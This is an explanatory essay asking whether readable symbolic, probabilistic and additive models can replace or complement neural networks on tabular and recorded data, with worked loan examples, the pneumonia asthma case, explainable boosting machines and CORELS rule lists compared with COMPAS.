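# Symbolic, Probabilistic and Neurosymbolic Models Outside Perception: Can Readable Models Replace or Complete Neural Networks?

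## What a readable model is, and where the question arises

A model is a procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction or a decision. Artificial intelligence has two long-standing ways of building one. In symbolic AI, people write the procedure as discrete statements with defined meanings, such as if–then rules, logical formulas or program code. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, and a training program adjusts the weights until the outputs fit many examples. Symbolic systems led early on, but neural networks overtook them by a wide margin in the early 2010s, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (November 2025).

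A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which number in the billions in large systems, and nobody can simply read them as rules. For images and sound, there is little choice but to accept this. But many important decisions start from material that people have already put into words or symbols, such as a row in a table, a set of recorded facts, a text or an equation. In these non-perceptual domains, a readable model might perform all or part of the network's task.

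### One loan, three models

Suppose that a bank must decide whether to lend to Ana, who is fictitious, as are her numbers. She has a secure job, missed one payment in the past year and spends 35% of her income on existing debts. The bank could use a list of rules:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts take more than 40% of income, refuse.
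3. Otherwise, approve.

Ana gets her loan because of line 3, and anyone can see that and what would have changed the decision. Logicians often write such rules as Horn clauses, in which any number of conditions lead to a single conclusion, such as "if A and B, then C". Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, give the equivalent textbook form, a series of statements joined by "or", at most one of them positive ("not A, or not B, or C"). These rules can't represent uncertainty, which is a weakness in lending because nobody knows for certain who will repay.

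A Bayes net handles doubt openly. It is a graph with one node for each variable, an arrow wherever one variable depends directly on another, and a table of probabilities at each node. Let the bank's net have four nodes: secure job, strained household budget, missed payment and default. One arrow runs from job to budget, and two more run from budget to missed payment and to default. According to the tables, 20% of people with secure jobs have strained budgets. Of people under strain, 60% miss a payment and 30% default; of everyone else, 10% miss a payment and 2% default. The bank cannot observe Ana's budget, but it can infer the chance of strain from her job and her missed payment:

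0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

Her chance of default is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 19%. Without the missed payment it would be about 5%. A bank that lends only below 10% turns her down. A critic can dispute any of these numbers, and can also dispute the graph, which has no arrow from missed payment to default and so assumes that a missed payment matters only as a sign of strain.

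Now take a very small neural network with two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, between input and output. "Job" and "missed" are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and "debt" is the share of income:

*h*₁ = max(0, 1.2 × missed + 2.0 × debt − 0.7 × job)

*h*₂ = max(0, 0.8 × job − 0.5 × missed + 2.0 × debt)

risk = σ(1.5 × *h*₁ − 0.8 × *h*₂ − 2.0)

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For Ana, *h*₁ is 1.2 and *h*₂ is 1.0, which gives a risk of about 27%. A person with a calculator can check this in a minute, but it is harder to say what *h*₁ and *h*₂ mean. *h*₁ might be called "financial pressure". But *h*₂ rises with a secure job and also with debt, and falls with a missed payment, yet a higher value lowers the estimated risk. No ordinary concept behaves like that, and there is no reason to expect *h*₂ to match one, because training only improves the fit to the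 examples.

### Steps that can be followed, symbols that mean what they say

The word "interpretable" covers two properties, and these models can have one without the other. A model is traceable if a person can follow its steps from input to output. A symbol is grounded if it stands for what its label describes. The rule list is traceable, and its symbols are grounded if the bank's records are right. The little network is traceable, but *h*₂ is not grounded because it has no label.

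The Bayes net may or may not be readable. Suppose the bank had no data on household budgets and used a program to fit the tables from jobs, payments and defaults alone. The program would find a hidden yes-or-no variable that accounts for the pattern, and an employee would label it "strained budget". Every step of the calculation could still be traced, but the label would be a guess. The variable could equally represent forgetfulness, and swapping its "yes" and "no" throughout the tables would not change any prediction about the other three variables.

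Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, retell a more alarming example. A driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require stopping, the system can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop whenever it should. Engineers then reuse the learned concepts in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights but must still stop for people. Although the vehicle follows its explicit rules, it may fail to stop for a person because it classifies the person as a red light.

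Zachary Lipton's distinctions are the usual reference here, and they cut the subject up somewhat differently. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
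- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure itself, for example well enough to prove that it will arrive at a unique solution.

Simulatability is traceability with a limit on size. Ana's network is within that limit, but a commercial one is too large. The limit also applies to symbolic models. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network, and critics raise the same objection to any rule system large enough to describe a whole world. Lipton also notes that a large model can take little effort to follow. A tree with a thousand end points may need only ten questions to reach any one of them, so a person could follow each decision without grasping the whole tree.

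Decomposability is similar to groundedness but weaker, because it requires only an intuitive explanation, which can be wrong. Lipton warns about this in linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a reader who took that weight as the vaccine's effect could get the direction backwards. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training method, not the finished model. The methods used to train linear models have it, but Lipton argues that those used to train deep networks do not.

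All three differ from an explanation written after the fact, such as a sentence that a second program produces to justify the first program's decision. Lipton points out that such explanations can be plausible but misleading, and that they are the only kind humans can offer about themselves.

### Why pixels are the hard case

A model is decomposable only if each input is meaningful on its own, and the brightness of one pixel is not. Shifting a photograph of a cat slightly to the left may change the value of nearly every pixel, though the picture still shows a cat. A reader could trace how a model applied a rule beginning "if pixel 4,017 is dark", but wouldn't understand what the rule meant.

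Belle and Marcus (2026) describe the difficulty in terms of size in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, writing that a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels would require 2^(16×16) propositions. That seems to be a mistake, because one true-or-false statement per pixel makes only 256 statements. The number of different images those statements can describe is 2^256, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. Each description is short, but nobody could realistically write rules to sort so many images using statements that mean nothing individually.

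Somebody defined what a column headed "missed payments" means before any model used it. The symbols in recorded facts ("this drug acts on this gene") and formulas are also defined in advance. Text is an intermediate case, because words have meanings but context shifts them. These predefined meanings are the reason to hope that readable models could do better outside perception. There is a precedent in commercial lending. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the last line of Ana's network, and gives interpretability as a reason.

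Lipton observes that linear models often match neural networks only after engineers have reworked the inputs into elaborate derived quantities that mean nothing to an outsider. In his work with colleagues on clinical records, linear models could approach a network's performance only with such inputs. For other tasks, researchers claim that readable models need not be any less accurate.

Leaving out perception removes only one of the obstacles that Belle and Marcus list for purely logical AI. The others are that nobody has a complete set of the relevant knowledge and that few statements are true without exception. Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984, ran into both. Its staff wrote common sense down as logic, in statements such as "people love their children", which is not true of everyone. The collection has more than 25 million axioms, according to Scientific American.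 The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told the magazine that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea". Bayes nets ease the problem of exceptions because they replace "always" with a probability. Belle and Marcus call them a reasonable compromise between expert knowledge and statistics.

### Replace, combine or recover

Someone who wants a readable model where a neural network is now used has three options. The most direct is to replace the network with rules, formulas or a sum of simple curves. Researchers have tried this for predicting death from pneumonia, reoffending and missing facts in large databases, and for finding physical laws. The second is to keep a network for what it does well and join it to an explicit symbolic part, making a neurosymbolic system, as researchers have done for protein design, logic puzzles and olympiad mathematics. The third is to leave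 the network as it is and work out from its weights what algorithm it has learned, which researchers have tried for arithmetic.

Combinations come in many forms. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted them into six types, which *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents in order of increasing integration:

1. An ordinary neural network. Its inputs and outputs may be symbols, such as words.
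2. A symbolic program that calls a network for hints. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, networks guide a search through possible moves.
3. A network and a symbolic component side by side. The network might turn a picture into a list of objects, and a program then answers questions about the list.
4. A network whose training follows symbolic rules.
5. A network with rules encoded in its weights or in its loss function, the penalty that training tries to reduce.
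6. Full fusion of the two, which Kautz said no existing system had achieved.

Several rival schemes exist, and none is generally accepted. Kautz's scale does not rank systems by readability. In types 2 and 3, the symbolic part remains a separate object that a person can inspect while the system runs, whereas in type 5 the rules are converted into numbers. Marra and colleagues prefer to keep the symbolic part separate for this reason. They add that a penalty during training only encourages a network to obey a rule, while a separate checking layer can reject an output that breaks it. Even when the symbolic part is separate, the explanation covers only the symbolic computation, not how the network produced the symbols.

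### The dispute over symbols

Lipton argues that people want readable models because the score a model learns to maximise rarely captures everything its owners care about. A hiring model's choices should be ethical and lawful as well as good for productivity, but nobody knows how to write ethics and the law into a formula. Others want guarantees, and in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a September 2022 news article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri gives the example of a bank transfer, where money that leaves one account must always appear in another, whether or not the software contains a neural network.

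Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known advocate of hybrids, doubts that networks alone will ever meet such demands. He and Belle argue that networks need too much data, cannot easily take in expert knowledge, break constraints and fail when conditions differ from those in training. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reports an experiment in which a hybrid succeeded in 95% of trials on a task with three blocks, against 34% for the best neural competitor. On a four-block version that it had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of trials and the networks failed. These robot tasks, however, involve only a handful of blocks and a few rules that are easy to state.

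Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the most prominent opponent. When Communications of the ACM asked him whether networks need a special mechanism for manipulating symbols, he answered "Absolutely not!" He said that humans have patterns of neural activity and no discrete symbols. He added that the standard training method requires practically every module to be differentiable. This means that a small change in a module's input must produce a calculable change in its output, which a yes-or-no rule does not offer. He also called explainability a "non-issue".

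The point about brains matters little to a bank that wants to read its loan model. The point about training was a serious engineering objection, but Marra and colleagues now list it among the field's misconceptions. Training requires knowing how the network's predictions should change, and a program can calculate or estimate this without differentiating the rules themselves. LeCun's remark on explainability is a value judgement, and Marra and colleagues partly agree with it, conceding that explanations may be optional where people already trust a model enough.

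The two camps disagree less about symbols than their tone suggests. In their 2022 essay *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun accept that intelligent systems manipulate symbols and ask whether engineers must build the ability in or whether a network can learn it. They think a network can learn it, and Noema's *Cognizant Machines* quotes them crediting that year's language models with "impressive abilities to manipulate symbols". Marcus replied, in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, that this was a "monumental concession". Perhaps it was, but a network that has learned to manipulate symbols is still as opaque as any other until somebody works out what it learned.

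Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, objects on historical grounds. In a 2019 essay he argued that systems built on human insight have repeatedly lost to systems that rely on computing power, search and learning. In the Scientific American article, he is quoted as saying that adding hand-crafted symbols is "probably a mistake". The same article gives a counterexample in Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which combines a network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. It also reports that most members of a large AI society who answered a 2025 survey thought networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence. The survey measured opinion, and its question was different from whether a model is readable.

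Developers already use symbolic methods with language models while the argument continues. Marra and colleagues hold that these methods are "already central" to the development of frontier models, in a paper that came out of a working group at a workshop of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, in October 2026. They mean solvers, which derive answers by fixed and sound rules, and proof checkers, which accept a proof only if every step follows. Language models call on such tools while answering, and developers use the tools' results to train them. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) similarly count many leading systems as neurosymbolic, including language models that write and run Python code.

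Both groups work in the field they are promoting, and part of the claim depends on definition. If any program that a network calls counts as symbolic AI, then hybrids have succeeded almost by definition. Belle and Marcus acknowledge a debate over whether a Python interpreter should count in the same way as a logic solver. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that people could call his plans for reasoning networks neurosymbolic if they liked. Delvecchio and colleagues define neurosymbolic AI more narrowly, as networks joined to solvers, logical rules or similar structures, and their survey of work from 2017 to 2024 is less optimistic. They found that researchers often test a new method on toy tasks tailored to its strengths, and they refused to draw comparisons from such results.

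## Pneumonia risk: an additive model in place of a neural network

Pneumonia led to over 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of more than $3 billion. In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh hoped that a computer model could identify patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of building such a model.

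The study used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. Each record had 46 variables, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The variables from chest X-rays were findings that a person had already noted, such as a collapsed lung. Each method learned from 9,847 records and was then tested on identifying likely survivors among the other 4,352.

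The neural network, with eight hidden units and about 600 weights, was among the best three of the eight methods. All the methods had error rates within one percentage point of each other, though one point matters when the rates are this low. Of the 30% of patients that each method rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. In repeated runs at that 30% level, the network's error rate averaged 0.9%, against 1.5% for a method that looks up the most similar past cases.

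### The asthma rule

Rich Caruana, a member of the project, later described what became of the network. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that another program in the comparison learned if–then rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, though counterintuitive. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

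As an invented example, suppose that 30% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if they stayed at home, 5% would die in intensive care, and 11% of other pneumonia patients die. If every asthmatic goes to intensive care, the recorded death rate is 5% for asthmatics and 11% for other patients, so any accurate model will predict a lower risk of death for asthmatics. A hospital that followed the model and sent asthmatics home would expose them to the 30% risk, which appears nowhere in the data.

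Researchers on the project had anticipated the general problem. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, warned that the records covered only hospital patients. Anyone who used them to decide who could stay at home had to assume that a patient at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home, which does not hold for patients with asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would give the cleanest data, but Cooper and colleagues ruled this out as unethical.

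If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network surely had too. The team knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the network without the asthma variable, but could not tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive prompt treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it. The research also gave doctors a readable tool. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) used data on 14,199 adult inpatients, evidently the same patients, to derive a rule that sorts patients into five risk classes.

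The network's lead over safer, simpler models was smaller than people often suggest. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On the 14,199 inpatients, the network led logistic regression by only about 0.02. On one of the project's datasets, they report a larger gap, with 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a different group of patients and predicted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. In that test, the rule learner scored 0.851 and a simple Bayes model 0.854, neither significantly worse than the best network's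 0.863. Logistic regression did unusually badly at 0.774, after scoring 0.828 with fewer training patients.

The rule learner was also harder to read than the story implies. Its rule sets in the 1997 comparison had 90 to 427 rules, and a weighted vote settled contradictions among them. A person could still pick out a single rule and object to it. The asthma rule does not appear in the 1995 or 1997 papers, so the evidence for the episode is Caruana's later account.

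### A sum of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the inpatient records with a model that people can edit as easily as logistic regression but that fits more complicated patterns. It is an additive model, which means that its prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each variable or pair of variables:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[*y*] is the probability of death, *p*. The function g converts this probability to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale with no upper or lower limit. The constant *b* is the baseline. Each *f_i* is a curve for one variable, such as age, and each *f_ij* is a heat map for two variables together. Basic logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. Microsoft Research developed the current version of the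 model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM).

Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe the fitting procedure, which goes round the variables one at a time:

1. Give every patient the baseline risk, here about 11%.
2. Subtract the predicted risk from what happened. A patient who died has an error of 0.89, and a survivor has an error of −0.11.
3. Fit a small decision tree to these errors, using age alone. It might split the patients at 67 and find that the average error is positive above that age and negative below it.
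4. Add a small fraction of those averages to the age curve, recalculate the errors and do the same for the next variable. After the last variable, start again with the first, and continue for many rounds.
5. Leave the finished curves as they are and rank all pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they explain. Add the best few pairs.

Each tree in the first four steps uses only one variable, so all the trees for age add up to a single step-shaped curve. Ordinary boosted trees, such as XGBoost's, can each use several variables, so they don't reduce to one curve per variable. For the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The spread among the 100 versions gave rough error bars. The model has 56 terms, made up of 46 single variables and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

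The example below uses an invented patient aged 86, with asthma and a very high fever. The contributions for age and fever follow the published curves, and the other two are made up.

| Term | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a risk of 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| All other terms together | −0.20 |
| Total | −1.35 |

The risk is 1/(1 + *e*^1.35), or about 21%. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero, which raises the risk to 26%, or reverse its sign, which raises it to 32%. Neither edit changes the other terms in the sum. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not change their average score.

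### What the curves revealed

Caruana and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first was predicting death from pneumonia, with patients divided into training and test sets as in the 1990s. The second was predicting readmission to hospital within 30 days of discharge, with 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 variables. The table gives each model's AUC. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

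| Model | Pneumonia death | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single variables | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs beat the random forest on both tasks and matched boosted trees on readmission. The comparison did not include a neural network, but if the 1990s network was about 0.02 better than logistic regression on the pneumonia data, its AUC would have been around 0.86, close to the additive model's. Most of the additive model's lead over logistic regression on that task seems to come from the shapes of its curves. Medical experts had cut age and other measurements into ranges for the logistic regression, and the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it had to use the same ranges.

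The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a graph. A doctor could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also looked suspicious, because both lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected that, as with asthma, these patients get care earlier or more aggressively.

The heart-rate curve exposed a fault in the data. It was high at both ends and featureless between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The hospitals' database stored a zero for any value that was normal or missing, and 91% of patients had their heart rate recorded as zero. In the terms used earlier, the model's steps were traceable, but this symbol was badly grounded because its zeros did not represent actual heart rates.

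A doctor who edits the asthma graph can see that it is wrong but cannot get the correct value from the records, because they contain no asthmatics who stayed at home. Setting the term to zero is safer than leaving it negative, but it still assumes that asthma adds no risk. The doctor has to choose the value from other knowledge. Caruana and colleagues did not test whether doctors make better decisions when they see such graphs, though researchers have tested this with other readable models.

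### Additive models against today's competitors

The EBM now has stronger rivals than logistic regression and random forests. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets, picked by hand from 1,053 used in earlier studies. The training sets ranged from about 500 to 250,000 rows. The models included the EBM, whose developers supplied the range of settings to try.

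It finished outside the top four in the main ranking, behind two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and two systems of boosted trees, LightGBM and CatBoost. Each entry in that ranking could combine many tuned versions of the same model. With ordinary tuning, which keeps only the best version, CatBoost came first.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system from chess. It compares models in pairs on each dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to win about ten of every eleven comparisons between them. Ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. A model whose error is a thousandth higher than another's on every dataset loses every comparison with it, just as it would if its error were twice as high.

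For a hospital or a bank, the size of a model's error matters more than its rank. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce figures from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that contains the EBM. The EBM and XGBoost scored almost the same at predicting who earns over $50,000 (0.928 against 0.927) and at detecting card fraud (0.981 each). On a small heart-disease dataset, the EBM scored 0.898, XGBoost 0.851 and logistic regression 0.895. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained the EBM themselves, it scored 0.887 on heart disease. The EBM's own developers selected these three datasets, so the results can't settle whether additive models generally predict as well as XGBoost, but they show that an additive model sometimes does.

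The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many other tables. Given a new table with some answers filled in, such a network predicts the missing answers without further training. One of them, TabPFNv2, clearly led the rest on the 33 TabArena datasets small enough for it, with at most 10,000 training rows. Some of the people behind TabArena also work on TabPFNv2, as they disclose. A user who wants the best score on a small table has good reason to try such a model, though it is far less readable than the network the Pittsburgh team turned down.

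It would help to know in advance which tables need such a model. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested whether hundreds of dataset properties, such as size or how much the columns overlap, could predict which model would perform best on the TabArena datasets. None reliably explained when neural networks beat trees. One was linked to the gap between foundation models and the rest, but it did not help predict which would perform better on a new dataset. The only useful signal concerned two of the latest foundation models, with TabICLv2 seeming to do better than TabPFN-2.6 when columns repeat each other's information. With only 51 datasets, the study could have missed a real pattern. For now, anyone who wants to know how much accuracy they would lose with an additive model has to train both kinds on their own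 data.

Even a perfect ranking would not reveal the asthma problem. TabArena divides each dataset into training and test rows at random, and includes only datasets judged suitable for this. In the pneumonia records, a random division puts asthmatics who had intensive care into both parts, so a model that rates asthma as protective scores better on the test. The harm would appear only after doctors acted on the predictions.

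In 2005, Cooper and colleagues made a serious case for preferring accuracy all the same, arguing that for a disease as common and costly as pneumonia, even a small improvement in prediction could bring large benefits. At one setting, their best network would have sent 394 of 686 test patients home, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, and five of them (1.8%) had such an outcome. These figures don't establish that more patients could be treated at home at no extra risk, because at least 114 of the network's 394 had been in hospital, and some may have done well because of it. Counting them as successes assumes they would have done as well at home, the same assumption that failed for asthma.

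### Reading the curves correctly

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, so an expert can look at every graph. The readmission model has 4,456, and Caruana and colleagues explain its predictions by listing the largest contributions for each patient. For one patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93%, the six largest contributions add up to about 1.5 on the log-odds scale. Going from the average risk of 8.9% to 93% takes nearly 5, so the six explain less than a third of the rise. The researchers acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and add that often fewer than a hundred are relevant to a given patient. It is still possible to trace a hundred small contributions, but few doctors would read them.

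Four of those six contributions came from counts of the patient's hospital stays: 40 ever, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. The four most recent stays are included in all four counts. Together the terms roughly triple the odds of readmission, but the fitting procedure could have split that effect among them in many other ways with little effect on the prediction. When variables overlap like this, their combined effect is more informative than any single curve. Similarly, the pneumonia records include a count of each patient's other diseases, which includes asthma, so a doctor who corrects the asthma graph changes only part of how the model uses asthma.

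To be readable, an additive model also needs variables that mean something to the reader. The variables in the card-fraud data are anonymised, so an EBM can draw a clear curve for each one, but readers can't tell what the curve describes. Liyanage and Thayasivam credit the EBM with "complete transparency", but in one experiment part of every prediction comes from a neural network that nobody can read. This network, an autoencoder, learns to compress each row of a table and reconstruct it. A second model turns the compressed rows into a starting score for each case, and the EBM's curves only correct that score. The average AUC rose by about 0.001 on card fraud and fell slightly on the other two datasets.

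Caruana and colleagues state that their model is not causal, although its curves are easy to read that way. They add that some of the graphs would change if variables were added or removed and the model retrained. For the patient with 40 hospital stays, large doses of the antibiotic amoxicillin raised the predicted risk. Taking the patient off amoxicillin would not lower the real risk, because the drug is probably a sign of an infection that won't clear. For another patient, the six largest contributions to the predicted risk all came from drugs, most of them for cancer or its treatment. Caruana and colleagues write that these six triple the odds of readmission, although the published contributions add up to 1.54, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. In either case, the drugs are a sign that the patient's cancer may not be responding to treatment.

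Spotting a false cause takes medical knowledge as well as a readable model. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is bad for the lungs. The 1990s team could read its logistic regression model and learned rules, but according to Caruana and colleagues it did not notice the similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease.

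## Reoffending: a short rule list against a commercial score

American courts use risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. One of the best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now Equivant. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), officials had used it to assess over a million offenders since 1998.

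COMPAS rates a person's risk from 1 to 10, using more than 130 pieces of information. Many come from a questionnaire that asks, for example, how often the person moved in the past year and whether a parent ever went to prison. The formula is a trade secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated to understand from those that are merely proprietary, and puts COMPAS in the second group. Experts designed it without standard machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it. Comparing a rule list with COMPAS therefore does not directly test it against a neural network, though the researchers also tested learned models that are hard to read, such as random forests.

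In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk, according to *Algorithmic fairness*, an article on regulation. ProPublica published its data, so other researchers could test whether a simpler model could do the same job.

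### Three rules and a default

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used 6,907 of the Florida records. Their program, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), produced this list:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18–20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
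3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Two invented defendants show how the list works. Ben is a 19-year-old man with no record, so line 1 predicts a new charge. Carl is 40 and has three prior offences. He is too old for the first two lines and one offence short of the third, so line 4 predicts no new charge. Ben's lawyer can point out that the prediction rests entirely on his age and sex, and that a 19-year-old woman with no record would get the opposite prediction. The lawyer could not make that argument about a COMPAS score because the formula is secret.

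### A search that ends in a proof

CORELS starts from 13 yes-or-no features, such as "male" or "aged 18–20", and combines them into about 122 conditions with one or two parts each. It then looks for the ordered list of rules with the lowest value of

R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The default line does not count as a rule. For the Florida data, the researchers set the penalty λ to 0.005, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it prevents errors on at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people.

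Checking every list of up to ten rules would take about 21 million years, by the researchers' estimate. CORELS avoids most of that work through branch and bound. It builds lists from the top, and because the first matching rule decides each case, no rule added lower down can undo an error made higher up. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of cases, for a total of 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. If a pair of opening rules already misclassifies 34% of cases, any list that begins with that pair will have a total of at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, so CORELS can discard all those lists without checking them.

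The program stops once it has either examined or ruled out every list. The best list it has found is then provably the best one for that objective. In one run on the Florida data, CORELS found this list within a second and took about a minute to prove that no other list was better.

CORELS saves a particularly large amount of search time with one shortcut, counting unavoidable errors in advance. If ten people have identical features, and six of them face a new charge while four do not, any model that uses only those features will be wrong about at least four of them. Without this shortcut, the search was still far from finished after two hours, which suggests that the Florida records contain many people with identical features but different outcomes.

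The proof holds only for the training records, the chosen penalty and the available conditions, including age bands that the researchers picked. It does not guarantee that the list will work on new defendants.

### Two-thirds right

To test that, Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and predicted each part with a list learned from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction of a new charge. Results varied by nearly two percentage points from one part to another, so the lists and COMPAS were effectively tied. Eight other methods, including logistic regression and random forests, did not differ significantly either.

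The researchers then allowed CORELS only age and prior offences. It found the same list all ten times. The list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, reached a similar result with a logistic regression on the same two variables. They describe this model as nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which has 137 variables.

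The comparison somewhat favours the rule lists, because they were trained on data from the county where the test took place. It also reduces the ten-point COMPAS score to yes or no, which discards some of its information. Still, these figures don't show that the hundred or so extra questions in COMPAS help much.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, who helped to develop CORELS, argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The usual explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the opaque one. A surrogate that agrees with the original in 90% of cases explains the other 10% incorrectly. Even a surrogate that always agreed might use different variables. ProPublica included race as a variable in a model it fitted to COMPAS scores, but this could not establish that COMPAS itself uses race, because race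 is correlated with age and criminal history.

Secrecy also makes it harder to combine a score with other facts. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Typing errors are another problem, because if clerks had a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 answers, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable models perform. She writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box. Her experience is broad, but it is that of one researcher and predates the tabular foundation models that now lead on small tables.

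### Many models, about equally good

Why should a readable model be as accurate as an opaque one? Rudin's answer relies on the Rashomon set, which takes its name from Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose score is within a small tolerance ε of the best:

{*f* : R(*f*) ≤ R(best) + ε}

If the best score is 0.345 and ε is 0.01, every model scoring 0.355 or less belongs to the set. Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one simple model. She presents this as a conjecture about typical data.

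Noise may explain why the set is often large. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), unpredictable outcomes make results vary more from sample to sample, which leads analysts to choose simpler kinds of model, and a larger fraction of those models come close to the best. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes older evidence from credit scoring. Bruce Hoadley, at Fair Isaac (now FICO), found that all his models with between 27 and 36 variables performed equally well. His additive models did better than the black boxes, possibly because they were easier to troubleshoot.

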